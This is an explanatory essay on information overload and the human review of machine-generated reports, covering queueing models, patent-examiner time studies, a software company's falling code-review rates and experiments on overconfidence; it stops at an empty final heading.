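# Information overload and human oversight: when machine-generated reports exceed what people can read or check

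## What is information overload, and what changes when machines write the reports?

Information overload occurs when a person or organisation has more material to process than their time and attention allow. Researchers in psychology and management developed the idea in the 1960s, when people mostly read what other people had written. Software now produces much of this material. A bank's monitoring system flags payments that look like fraud, a military system recommends targets, and a language model (a program that generates text in response to instructions) drafts a market analysis. A machine-generated report is any alert, recommendation, summary or document that an automated system produces for a person to act on.

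Organisations usually keep a person responsible for what happens after a machine produces a report. *Like drinking from a firehose*, by Tate and Yang, two information-management researchers in New Zealand, describes this "human in the loop" as someone who reviews the output and has the authority to overturn it. Organisations want this person for legal and reputational reasons, since software cannot bear responsibility for a decision. The arrangement depends on the person having time to review the output.

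### The term and its definitions

People complained about having too much to read long before the term "information overload" existed. In the thirteenth century, the Dominican friar Vincent of Beauvais lamented the multitude of books and the shortness of time. The new idea around 1960 was that a person has a measurable capacity for taking in information, and that exceeding it has consequences.

James G. Miller, an American psychologist and systems theorist, stated this as a hypothesis in a series of articles in the early 1960s. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, traces the background. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication describes a channel that can carry a limited number of bits per second (a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options). Psychologists applied this model to people. In 1952 W. E. Hick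 gave his subject ten lamps and ten matching keys, and varied how many of the lamps might light. Reaction time fitted the formula t(n) = b log(n + 1), where n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant. People seemed to behave like channels, and several experiments of this type put their capacity at around 6 bits per second, though others gave two to four times as much.

Miller proposed that as input to a living system increases, its output rises, levels off at capacity, and then falls towards zero, whereas an ideal channel would keep delivering at its maximum rate. In a 1957 experiment behind this proposal, people responded to numerals shown on a screen at increasing speed. They made more errors, and the rate at which they transmitted information correctly levelled off and then dropped. Taylor thought the reason for the fall was unclear, though Miller attributed it to confusion,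 and that capacity itself was hard to pin down. In one study, practice eliminated the difference in speed between responding to two lights and responding to four, so a capacity measured in the laboratory is a poor guide to what a trained analyst can handle.

The political scientist Bertram Gross used the phrase "information overload" in *The Managing of Organizations* (1964), and Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) made it popular. In the definition writers now quote most often, overload occurs when the input to a system exceeds its capacity to process it. Writers often attribute that definition to Gross, but Speier, Valacich and Vessey credit it to Milford and Perry (1977) in *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making* (1999).

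Management researchers never settled on one definition of information overload. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles and listed seven definitions. Some place overload at the point where extra information starts to make decisions worse. Others are based on feelings such as stress or confusion. In the definition that Eppler and Mengis call classic, overload exists when information-processing requirements exceed information-processing capacities. Schick, Gordon and Haka restated this definition in terms of time in 1990, so that a person is overloaded when the work requires more time than is available.

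The definition based on hours is the most useful for oversight. An organisation can calculate the hours in advance and, unlike the definition based on feeling, this one covers a reviewer who approves everything unread and feels calm. However, the hours needed per report vary with the report and the reader. Eppler and Mengis cite older work suggesting that a heavier load can raise a person's capacity, up to a point, and later studies in which novelty, ambiguity and complexity matter as well as quantity.

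### Simon on attention

Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) treats information overload as an economic problem. Simon compares information to his neighbours' pet rabbits. As the rabbits multiply, lettuce runs short, and whether there are too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to allocate it.

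In extracts reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), Simon then makes an argument more relevant to oversight, that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He used to tell friends to calculate what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions.

Simon gives the example of a foreign office that overlooked the attention that reading takes. In busy periods its teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches, so the office replaced them with much faster line printers, which moved the delay from the machines to the readers. Apparently nobody had asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, up to the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces the passage in which Simon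 complains about this.

Simon concluded from this that a computer or a new department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. This design rule is a fairly good test of automated systems. Software that condenses ten thousand sensor readings into five alerts passes, but software that expands a two-line instruction into fifty pages fails, however good the pages are, unless they replace something longer that people would otherwise have had to read.

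### Reading, checking and deciding

Oversight covers three tasks. Reading means taking in a report's contents. Checking means finding out whether the report is true by going back to its source, such as the payment record, the image or the cited document. Deciding means choosing whether and how to act on it.

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed Simon's paper on the same panel, divided attention into more steps. In Caulfield's summary, a person has to notice something, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. The list has no separate step for verification. That is reasonable for someone who watches the world directly, but a person who works from reports relies on descriptions that may be wrong.

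A person can do one of these tasks without doing the others. Martin Shubik, an economist on the same panel, remarked that one can swindle unwary shareholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Such a shareholder may read every line without checking any of it. A technician may confirm that an alarm is genuine but have no authority to shut down the plant. An organisation that says a person "reviewed" each report could mean any of the three tasks.

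Checking is usually the slowest step. Review load is the number of reports multiplied by the hours needed to check each one properly. Review capacity is the number of hours of competent checking an organisation can supply in a given period. When load exceeds capacity, either unchecked reports pile up or people approve reports without checking them properly.

Review load is the time needed to check reports properly. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a check that needs twenty has not reduced the load, because eighteen minutes of work remain undone. Review capacity includes only time from people competent in the subject, so ten extra hours from people who do not know it add nothing.

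### What machine authorship changes

The largest change is in how effort is divided between writing a report and checking it. Tate and Yang describe staff who use generative tools to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting. They estimate that a document's author once supplied about 80 percent of the total effort and the reviewer 20, but that the author now supplies less than 20 percent and the reviewer more than 80. Their estimates followed an industry panel and conversations with organisations, and nobody timed the work, so the exact split deserves little weight. The fall in drafting time is easier to believe. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, cites a trade-magazine account of a California firm where language models cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes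 to 45 seconds.

Checking reports has not become easier at nearly the same rate as writing them, because a checker needs access to the records, places or people that a report describes. Plausible text can be written without that access, and producing a draft faster does not make those sources easier to reach. Whether software can also take over the checking is a separate question.

Review capacity may shrink at the same time. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to use AI tools to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Tate and Yang also warn that overloaded experts resign, and that the junior colleagues who replace them may be more willing to trust the output and sign it off quickly.

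Fluent prose is also much weaker evidence of careful research than it used to be. Readers could once treat careful writing as a rough sign of careful research and save the long check for sloppy reports. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has collected evidence on fifty kinds of interaction in which effort used to act as a filter. He rates a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye, which covered 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on a freelancing site, as the best of this evidence. In Narayanan's summary, using an AI writing tool raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, a relative increase of about half, while the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51 percent. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead.

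Job applicants have a motive to impress that an alerting system lacks, so that effect may not be the same size for reports inside an organisation. But the same mechanism should apply. When a careful tone takes no effort to produce, readers can no longer use it to choose quickly which reports deserve twenty minutes of their time.

Errors also spread differently when one system writes all the reports. Suppose it reads 4/3 as 3 April instead of 4 March because it treats the first number as the month. Every report that depends on such a date will contain the same mistake. A hundred human authors also make mistakes, but mostly different ones, and one author may notice another's. Agreement among many reports from one system is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. But once somebody finds the fault, a single correction can remove it from all later reports, which a memo to a hundred authors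 would not achieve.

Reviewers of machine-generated reports also often have nobody to ask about a figure that looks odd. When a colleague wrote the report, a two-minute conversation about where the figure came from can replace an hour of searching. A reviewer can ask a language model to explain its draft, but the explanation is more generated text that needs checking. The employee who requested the draft may not be able to help either, since Tate and Yang found people producing reports in fields where they had no expertise. Some alerting systems log the data behind each alert, and a good log saves some of the searching.

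### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a system issues 1,000 reports a day, each 600 words long, and that an analyst can read for six hours a day at 240 words a minute. Each report takes two and a half minutes to read. The analyst can read 86,400 words a day, but the reports total 600,000, so reading every report once would take about seven analysts.

Checking 1,000 reports at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, a full working day for about 56 analysts.

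| Task | Minutes per report | Hours per day | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 2.5 | 42 | 7 |
| A 5-minute check | 5 | 83 | 14 |
| A 20-minute check | 20 | 333 | 56 |
| A 60-minute check | 60 | 1,000 | 167 |

The number of staff needed depends almost entirely on how long a proper check takes, so an organisation that has never timed one does not know its review load.

Seven analysts together have 42 working hours a day. In that time they can read all 1,000 reports without checking any, or check 126 and leave 874 unopened. If a manager requires an approval for every report, each one gets about two and a half minutes, which is just long enough to read it once. The records will then contain 1,000 approvals a day for reports that nobody has checked. None of these options leaves time to decide what to do.

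When people wrote the reports, it was hard to produce more than reviewers could read. Under the older 80/20 split between writing and reviewing, a report that takes 20 minutes to review took 80 minutes to write. An office that produced 1,000 a day therefore needed about 222 full-time writers to keep 56 reviewers busy, and somebody had to agree to pay those writers. With an automated system, the office no longer needs the writers, but it still needs the 56 reviewers, and another 56 if it doubles the output.

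The case for running such a system with seven analysts, or with one, rests on two claims. The first is that more reports leave the organisation better informed, even when they are unchecked. Shubik denied that the best information system is necessarily the one that processes the most data. But Deutsch gave a reason to take the claim seriously, which is that some duplication protects an organisation from losing an important item to a single filter. The second claim is that a person who approves the output controls it. That is true only if the person could have reached a different answer, and two and a half minutes is not long to reach one, particularly for someone prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have worked with very large volumes of reports for decades, and their experience bears on both claims.

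## What happens when reports arrive faster than people can check them?

An organisation can check every report it receives only if its reviewers have enough time. Naito (2026) writes this condition in *Flow-by-Flow* as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of reports per period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. The office in the earlier example needed 333 hours of reviewer time a day and had 42.

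When V × L exceeds C, the share of reports that can be properly checked is at most C ÷ (V × L), or about 13 percent for this office. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for checking that software can do at any volume, such as confirming that a column of figures adds up. Suppose software can do a fifth of the checking and staff have time for half of the rest. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of reports doubles but staff time stays the same, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If software can do all of the checking, the share stays at 1 however many reports arrive, so the constraint applies only to checking that requires a person.

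### Waiting times below full capacity

A queue forms well before a team's load reaches its capacity, because reports arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. A reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock cannot use that time to check reports that will arrive together at eleven.

Queueing theory has a standard result for the average wait, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

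- W is the average time a report waits before anyone starts to check it.
- S is the average time that a check takes.
- ρ (rho) is utilisation, the number of arrivals per hour multiplied by S in hours.
- c² is the squared coefficient of variation, which measures how much checking times differ. It equals their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is 0 if every check takes exactly the same time.

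The formula assumes that reports arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer (or a team that works as one) checks them one at a time. For example, a reviewer who averages six minutes a report, with ordinary variability (c² = 1), can check ten an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait (minutes) | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.5 |
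| 8 | 0.80 | 24 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 54 | 8 |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 114 | 18 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 594 | 98 |

When 11 reports arrive an hour and the reviewer can check 10, the backlog grows by one report an hour and never settles at a stable average. After a 40-hour week the reviewer is 40 reports behind, or four hours of work. After 50 such weeks the backlog is 2,000 reports.

Variability makes waits longer at every load. With c² = 5, which could describe a stream of routine alerts with an occasional long investigation, the 24-minute wait becomes 72. Bursts of reports also lengthen waits. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how unevenly reports arrive. If that measure is 4, the 24 minutes become 60. One incident often sets off many alerts at once, so the table probably understates waits for alerting systems.

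The same formula shows how much a team can shorten the wait by checking less. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who cuts the average check from six minutes to five reduces the average wait from 114 minutes to 19. A manager who watches only the queue would see a large improvement, but if the check needed six minutes, the reviewer is now skipping a sixth of the work on every report.

### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

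In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use the formula to compare two ways of handling the same tasks. In the manual method, people do all the work. In the AI method, software drafts the work, which takes almost no human time, and a person reviews it. The reviewer misses some errors, and the same team has to fix them later. The average human time per task in the AI method is the review time plus the probability of a missed error multiplied by the average time to repair one.

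In their illustration, a manual task takes one hour, with little variation (c² = 0.10). An AI draft takes half an hour to review, and 15 percent of drafts come back for rework. That rework must average about 2 hours 20 minutes to fit their other figures. Average human time per task falls from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25 because most tasks now take half an hour and a few take nearly three hours.

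The average wait is longer with AI if arrivals would keep the manual team busy less than about 76 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual tasks and 42 for AI drafts. Above 76 percent, the wait is shorter with AI. The saving in average time then outweighs the added variability, because even a small saving shortens the wait considerably when a team is close to its limit. At 90 percent, the average waits are roughly 5 hours with the manual method and 3 with AI.

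Bartolucci and Vivo count only the time before work on a task begins. Handling a task takes nine minutes less with AI, so the AI method is never much more than a minute slower from arrival to completion. On these numbers, the queue lengthens, but the person waiting for the result would hardly notice. The delay would be larger if rework were rarer but took longer. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism. The most important ones, how often errors return and how long they take to fix, are also the hardest to measure, because an organisation has to follow each task long after someone has approved it.

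The second result, which matters more for oversight, concerns how long a reviewer should spend on each draft to minimise the total loss from missed errors and delay. The reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. A missed error causes a loss K, review removes errors at a rate κ, and θ is the loss that an extra hour of review causes by delaying everything else in the queue. The best policy is to check a draft only if π is greater than θ/(κK), and to spend longer on riskier drafts. A longer queue raises θ, which raises this threshold, so drafts with a higher probability of error go unchecked.

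In one of their examples, a shift towards riskier drafts makes the team busier and raises the threshold from 11 percent to 33 percent. By their formula, a draft with an even chance of being wrong gets about 46 minutes of review before the shift and 13 after it. The reviewer also stops checking a draft once its remaining risk falls to the threshold, so every checked draft still has an 11 percent chance of error before the shift and a 33 percent chance after it.

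This reviewer lets reports through unread without being lazy or biased, and any fatigue or misplaced trust would add to the number. But the policy is rational only for the weights it gives to mistakes and delay. At a given level of congestion, a tenfold increase in K cuts the threshold to a tenth, so an organisation whose mistakes kill people should tolerate very long queues before it lets reports through unread. It will do so only if the reviewer feels the consequences of a mistake as sharply as those of a delay, and delay is usually much easier for a supervisor to see. The policy also needs a reviewer who can judge risk at a glance, which is harder when the reports are fluent machine-written prose.

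### When AI relieves the queue

AI can rescue an overloaded team under two conditions in this model. Review plus expected rework has to take less human time than the manual task, and the team has to send enough of its tasks through the AI method. With λ for the number of tasks arriving per hour, C for the hours of work the team supplies per hour, and τ for average human time per task, the share sent to AI has to be greater than

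(λ × τ_manual − C) ÷ (λ × (τ_manual − τ_AI)).

Suppose 1.1 tasks an hour reach a team that can do one hour of work per hour. If each task takes the team 1 hour manually and 0.85 hours with AI, the team must use AI for at least 61 percent of tasks to keep up. If 1.2 tasks arrive each hour, using AI for all of them still requires 1.02 hours of work per hour, so the queue grows. A 15 percent time saving can therefore absorb an overload of up to about 18 percent. The AI's drafting speed does not enter into these calculations.

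The result also depends on which costs the organisation counts. If customers, auditors or another department deal with the missed errors, the team's figures don't include that rework, and the AI method looks cheaper than it is.

Bartolucci and Vivo assume a fixed number of arrivals. This fits a claims office where software helps with claims that people would have filed anyway, but it fits machine-generated reports less well, because easier drafting gives people a reason to request more of them. In the example above, an 18 percent rise in volume cancels the whole saving.

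### When volume keeps growing

Naito considers a load that starts at W₀ and grows by a fixed percentage g each year, reaching W₀(1 + g)^t after t years. Capacity starts higher, at C₀, and rises by a fixed amount aC₀ each year, as it would if an office hired the same number of reviewers annually, so after t years it is C₀(1 + at). Because compound growth at any positive rate eventually overtakes linear growth, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity the organisation had at the start.

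Extra capacity delays overload by surprisingly little. If the workload grows at an annual rate g and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays overload by ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, or 2.6 years at 30 percent growth. The delay is somewhat longer if capacity is also growing. At the same growth rate, an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds 15 percent of its original staff each year is overloaded after about 4.7 years. An office that starts at double that size and hires twice as many people each year is overloaded after about 8.4 years. With flat capacity, permanently cutting the workload by 95 percent delays overload by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate from 30 to 15 percent nearly doubles whatever time is left, which is why Naito proposes capping submissions.

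Naito calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its weakest assumption is that load compounds. Naito cites a finding that researchers who adopted language models increased their output of preprints by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background, and a surge at the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Both increases are large, but neither shows compounding, because the first is a single step per author, as Naito acknowledges, and the second covers a single month. Growth that comes from people adopting a tool should slow once most of them have it, although a better tool could start it again.

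The argument also holds only if the organisation does not control the submitters, as is the case for patent offices, courts and journals. A bank that sets the threshold for its own fraud alerts can reduce their number at any time. Naito excludes cases of this type and gives the example of AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, whose caseload the hospital controls. Organisations also control many of the systems that produce their internal alerts and recommendations, so when such a system produces more than staff can check, that is usually the organisation's choice.

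It is reasonable to assume that hiring increases checking capacity linearly. An organisation could avoid overload if its capacity grew by at least the same percentage as its load, but the number of trained reviewers is unlikely to grow by 30 percent a year for long. Software's checking capacity might grow that fast, though Naito objects that where a person is accountable, somebody still has to check the software.

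Nobody has measured whether the time needed per report is rising. Naito expects it to rise, because a reader who does not know where a text came from has to work out whether each passage is a measurement, an inference or a guess. In a simulation, Naito assumes that the time per report rises by 10 to 40 percent a year and the volume of reports by 10 to 27 percent. In the median run, an organisation that only adds reviewers becomes overloaded in year 5. That date deserves little weight, because the load grows by at least 21 percent a year under these ranges, so early overload is nearly built into the assumptions. The comparison between adding capacity and slowing growth is more reliable, since it holds for any positive growth rate.

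### Better accuracy and more missed errors

More accurate reports need less checking, but accuracy has to improve fast enough to offset both the growth in volume and the weaker checking that comes with it. Suppose a system issues 1,000 reports, 5 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, missing 10. A better system then issues 5,000 reports with half the error rate, but the same reviewers have less time for each report and catch 40 percent of the errors, missing 75.

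| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong | 50 (5%) | 125 (2.5%) |
| Caught | 40 (80%) | 50 (40%) |
| Missed | 10 | 75 |

Missed errors rise from 10 to 75 because there are more errors and reviewers miss a larger share of them. Five times as many reports at half the error rate contain two and a half times as many errors, and the share missed triples from 20 percent to 60 percent. To hold missed errors at 10, reviewers would have to catch 92 percent of errors while handling five times as many reports.

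The organisation would have trouble noticing the rise in missed errors, because it knows only about the errors its reviewers catch. Those fall from 4 percent of reports to 1 percent. A manager who saw that figure would conclude that quality had improved fourfold, even though the share of reports with errors that reviewers miss had risen from 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

Whether 75 missed errors are worse than 10 depends on what the reports are for. The better system also produces 4,875 correct reports, compared with 950 from the older one, and for sales leads that gain easily outweighs the extra errors. Naito argues that the number of failures matters more than the rate when errors can do severe or irreversible harm. In Naito's example, an agency's applications triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. The argument seems right for drug approvals or target lists,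 at least where the additional correct reports do not prevent harm on a similar scale.

The fall from 80 percent to 40 percent is an assumption, and the argument needs evidence that people catch less when they have less time.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012. Examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application. The office sets the time allowed according to the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by roughly 10 to 15 percent. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

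Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so their result does not depend on whether people who reach senior grades were more lenient all along. Supervisors also assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so senior examiners do not receive better inventions than junior ones.

As patent examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and their time per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 19 percentage points in the full sample, or about 11 after adjusting for years of experience. It rose by 9 points among a smaller group of examiners who made the whole climb during the study period. The average grant rate was 68 percent. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner has to assemble an argument from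 several earlier documents. The law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can state a reason for rejection, so they grant more patents when they have less time to find one.

Promotion reduces supervision as well as time, and this is the most serious alternative explanation for the rise in grant rates. Examiners gain the right to sign off some of their own work part-way through GS-13, and all of it at GS-14. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which cut time without changing supervision. Growing leniency with age does not fit the pattern well either, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and, among GS-14 examiners, then drifted down by about 2 percentage points after five or six years in the grade.

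The evidence that the additional patents were mistakes is less direct. In their 2017 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, and nobody re-examined the applications. Owners were generally less likely to renew the patents an examiner granted after these promotions, and later patents cited them less. This suggests the patents were weaker, though a valid patent can be commercially worthless. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports a later estimate by the same researchers that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

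Halving the time did not turn examination into a formality, since the change was gradual and senior examiners still turned down many applications. But the cut was much smaller than the one in the worked example, where an analyst had two and a half minutes for a check that needed twenty.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which AI increased the number of items to review. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

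The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and based their estimates on the 564 developers with at least three active months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of that rise, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is an increase of about 1.5 times.

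Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, because the volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. The share with a substantive review, in which a person wrote a comment, fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent. The share that people approved without a comment stayed at about half. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

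The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and since there were more reviewers, the total number of substantive reviews probably increased. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the additional volume exceeded it. If the shares apply to the growth in volume, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

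The waiting times also indicate that the company shortened its queue by letting changes bypass reviewers. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took about 66 hours or more from first commit to completion, and overall times then fell. Among changes that received a substantive review, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of nearly 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

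Other evidence suggests the pattern is common but not universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed such traces. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without explicit review.

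*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five AI agents it studied merged faster than human ones, although those from four of the five drew more comments on average. At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, in a comparison of changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The types of task probably explain much of the difference, since people may give agents small, well-defined jobs.

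### What the flat merge and revert rates show

He and colleagues found few signs that the company's code had got worse with so much less human review. They describe the share of pull requests that merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 percent to 85. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the analysis allowed for how busy they were.

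This is evidence against a sudden collapse, because reverts should have jumped if much of the unreviewed code had broken the product within days. The result is also consistent with a more optimistic explanation, that the lost human reviews had caught little or that the AI reviewers caught as much.

The merge rate adds almost nothing to this, because it depends on the review itself. A reviewer who approves everything produces a merge rate of 100 percent. He et al. make the same point and put more trust in what happened after merging.

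Reverts have a different weakness, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. Developers won't revert a security hole that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years. They may also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while pull requests as a whole rose 1.8 times, but the researchers could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Reverts also stayed a flat share of a growing total, so the number of reverts per developer still rose 1.4 times.

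The company's figures therefore don't show whether the missing reviews were unnecessary or whether there are faults that nobody has found yet. Finding out would require fully checking a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed and comparing the faults with those in a similar sample from before the surge.

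## How does volume affect the judgement and attention of the person reading?

In the calculations so far, an hour of checking removes the same share of errors whether it is the reviewer's first of the day or the eighth, and whether half the reports are wrong or one in a thousand. Experiments on judgement and attention contradict both assumptions. They are also relevant to the claim that more reports leave an organisation better informed, for which there is a mathematical proof.

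### The proof that free evidence cannot hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use a probability based on everything they know about the race, and not one based on the jockey alone. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. The British statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note ten years later. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. If an observation costs nothing, Good showed, then looking first and choosing afterwards never has a lower expected utility than choosing at once. (Expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.)

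Suppose a bank is holding 100 payments, 20 of them fraudulent. Releasing a fraudulent payment costs $100 and blocking a genuine one costs $10. An officer who cannot tell the payments apart should block them all, at a cost of $800, because releasing them all would cost $2,000. Now suppose the officer can see whether each payment came from a device the customer had used before. New devices account for 18 of the 20 fraudulent payments and 16 of the 80 genuine ones. The officer blocks the 34 payments from new devices and releases the other 66, which costs 16 × $10 + 2 × $100 = $360.

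The general proof compares two quantities, where the A_j are the available acts, the E_k are the possible findings, and EU(A_j | E_k) is the expected utility of an act given a finding:

- Choosing now: max_j Σ_k P(E_k) EU(A_j | E_k)
- Looking first: Σ_k P(E_k) max_j EU(A_j | E_k)

Looking before choosing cannot have a lower expected value than choosing now, because someone who looks first can either keep their original choice or pick a different act for each possible finding. Good applied this result to stored records too, because consulting a record is itself an observation. His argument implies that an organisation should read every report in its database if reading takes practically no time or effort.

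But reading takes time. In the example, the device information saves $440 over 100 payments, or $4.40 each. If the officer's time costs $60 an hour, looking it up is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4.4 minutes per payment, or even less if other payments are waiting. McLaughlin (1970) argued in *Rationality and Total Evidence* that a rational inquirer should look for the optimal amount of evidence rather than all of it.

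The proof also assumes that the reader weighs evidence correctly. Suppose the officer learns how old each customer's account is, and that half of the payments in every group, fraudulent or genuine, come from old accounts. Account age is then irrelevant, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. But an officer who finds an old account reassuring releases half of the 34 suspicious payments, including 9 of the 18 frauds. The bank now loses $1,100 on released frauds and $80 on blocked genuine payments, for a total of $1,180, compared with $800 if the officer had read nothing and blocked every payment.

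Even a perfectly rational person can sometimes do better by leaving available information unread. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by reading a plot summary first. Cases where learning a fact changes what the options are worth seem rare in review work, where misjudging the weight of evidence is much more common.

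### Clinicians and horse-race handicappers

The best-known experiment on the subject is psychologist Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave 32 judges (eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates) a young man's case file in four parts, covering successive periods of his life. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, each with five options, and said how confident they were. Their accuracy was 26 percent after the first part and 28 percent after the fourth, when guessing would have scored 20 percent. Their confidence rose from 33 percent to 53 percent. They also changed fewer answers at each stage, so the later material seems mostly to have made them surer of views they had already formed.

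The psychologist Paul Slovic found the same pattern among expert horse-racing bettors. He described the work in a 1973 talk at an investment-research meeting, titled *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight experienced handicappers chose from a list of 88 variables on a standard past-performance chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each picked the five he most wanted, then the 10, 20 and 40. Each man then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, with the names removed, four times per race, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables.

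As the number of variables rose from five to 40, the share of winners the handicappers picked stayed at about 17 percent on average, while their confidence rose from about 19 percent to more than 30 percent. Three of the eight became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident.

Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. Their rankings changed more between the two attempts when they had more information, according to the passage of the talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020). Such inconsistency is a separate problem for an organisation that relies on reviewers, because identical reports should receive the same verdict.

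Both experiments have limits that later retellings tend to leave out. Slovic's handicappers chose their best five variables first, so the other 35 were less useful by their own ranking and were unlikely to improve their predictions much. With 40 races and a success rate of 17 percent, chance would typically move one person's score by about 6 percentage points, so the split between those who improved and those who got worse may be due to chance. Slovic's study was also still under way when he gave the talk. Oskamp's judges all read about the same man, and they scored so close to guessing that the file may not have contained the answers.

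The rise in confidence is better supported than the lack of change in accuracy, because other researchers have found it with other materials. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), people who knew college football well predicted the results of games. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people base their confidence on how much they have been told, without allowing for how little of it they can combine.

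Extra information can even make people less accurate. In four experiments by Hall, Ariss and Todorov, reported in *The illusion of knowledge*, people predicted the winners of professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score. Half of them also saw the team names. The names made basketball fans more confident and less accurate, because the fans relied less on the statistics. The case resembles that of the officer with the old accounts, except that the fans' knowledge was real and they gave it too much weight.

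### What Heuer told intelligence analysts

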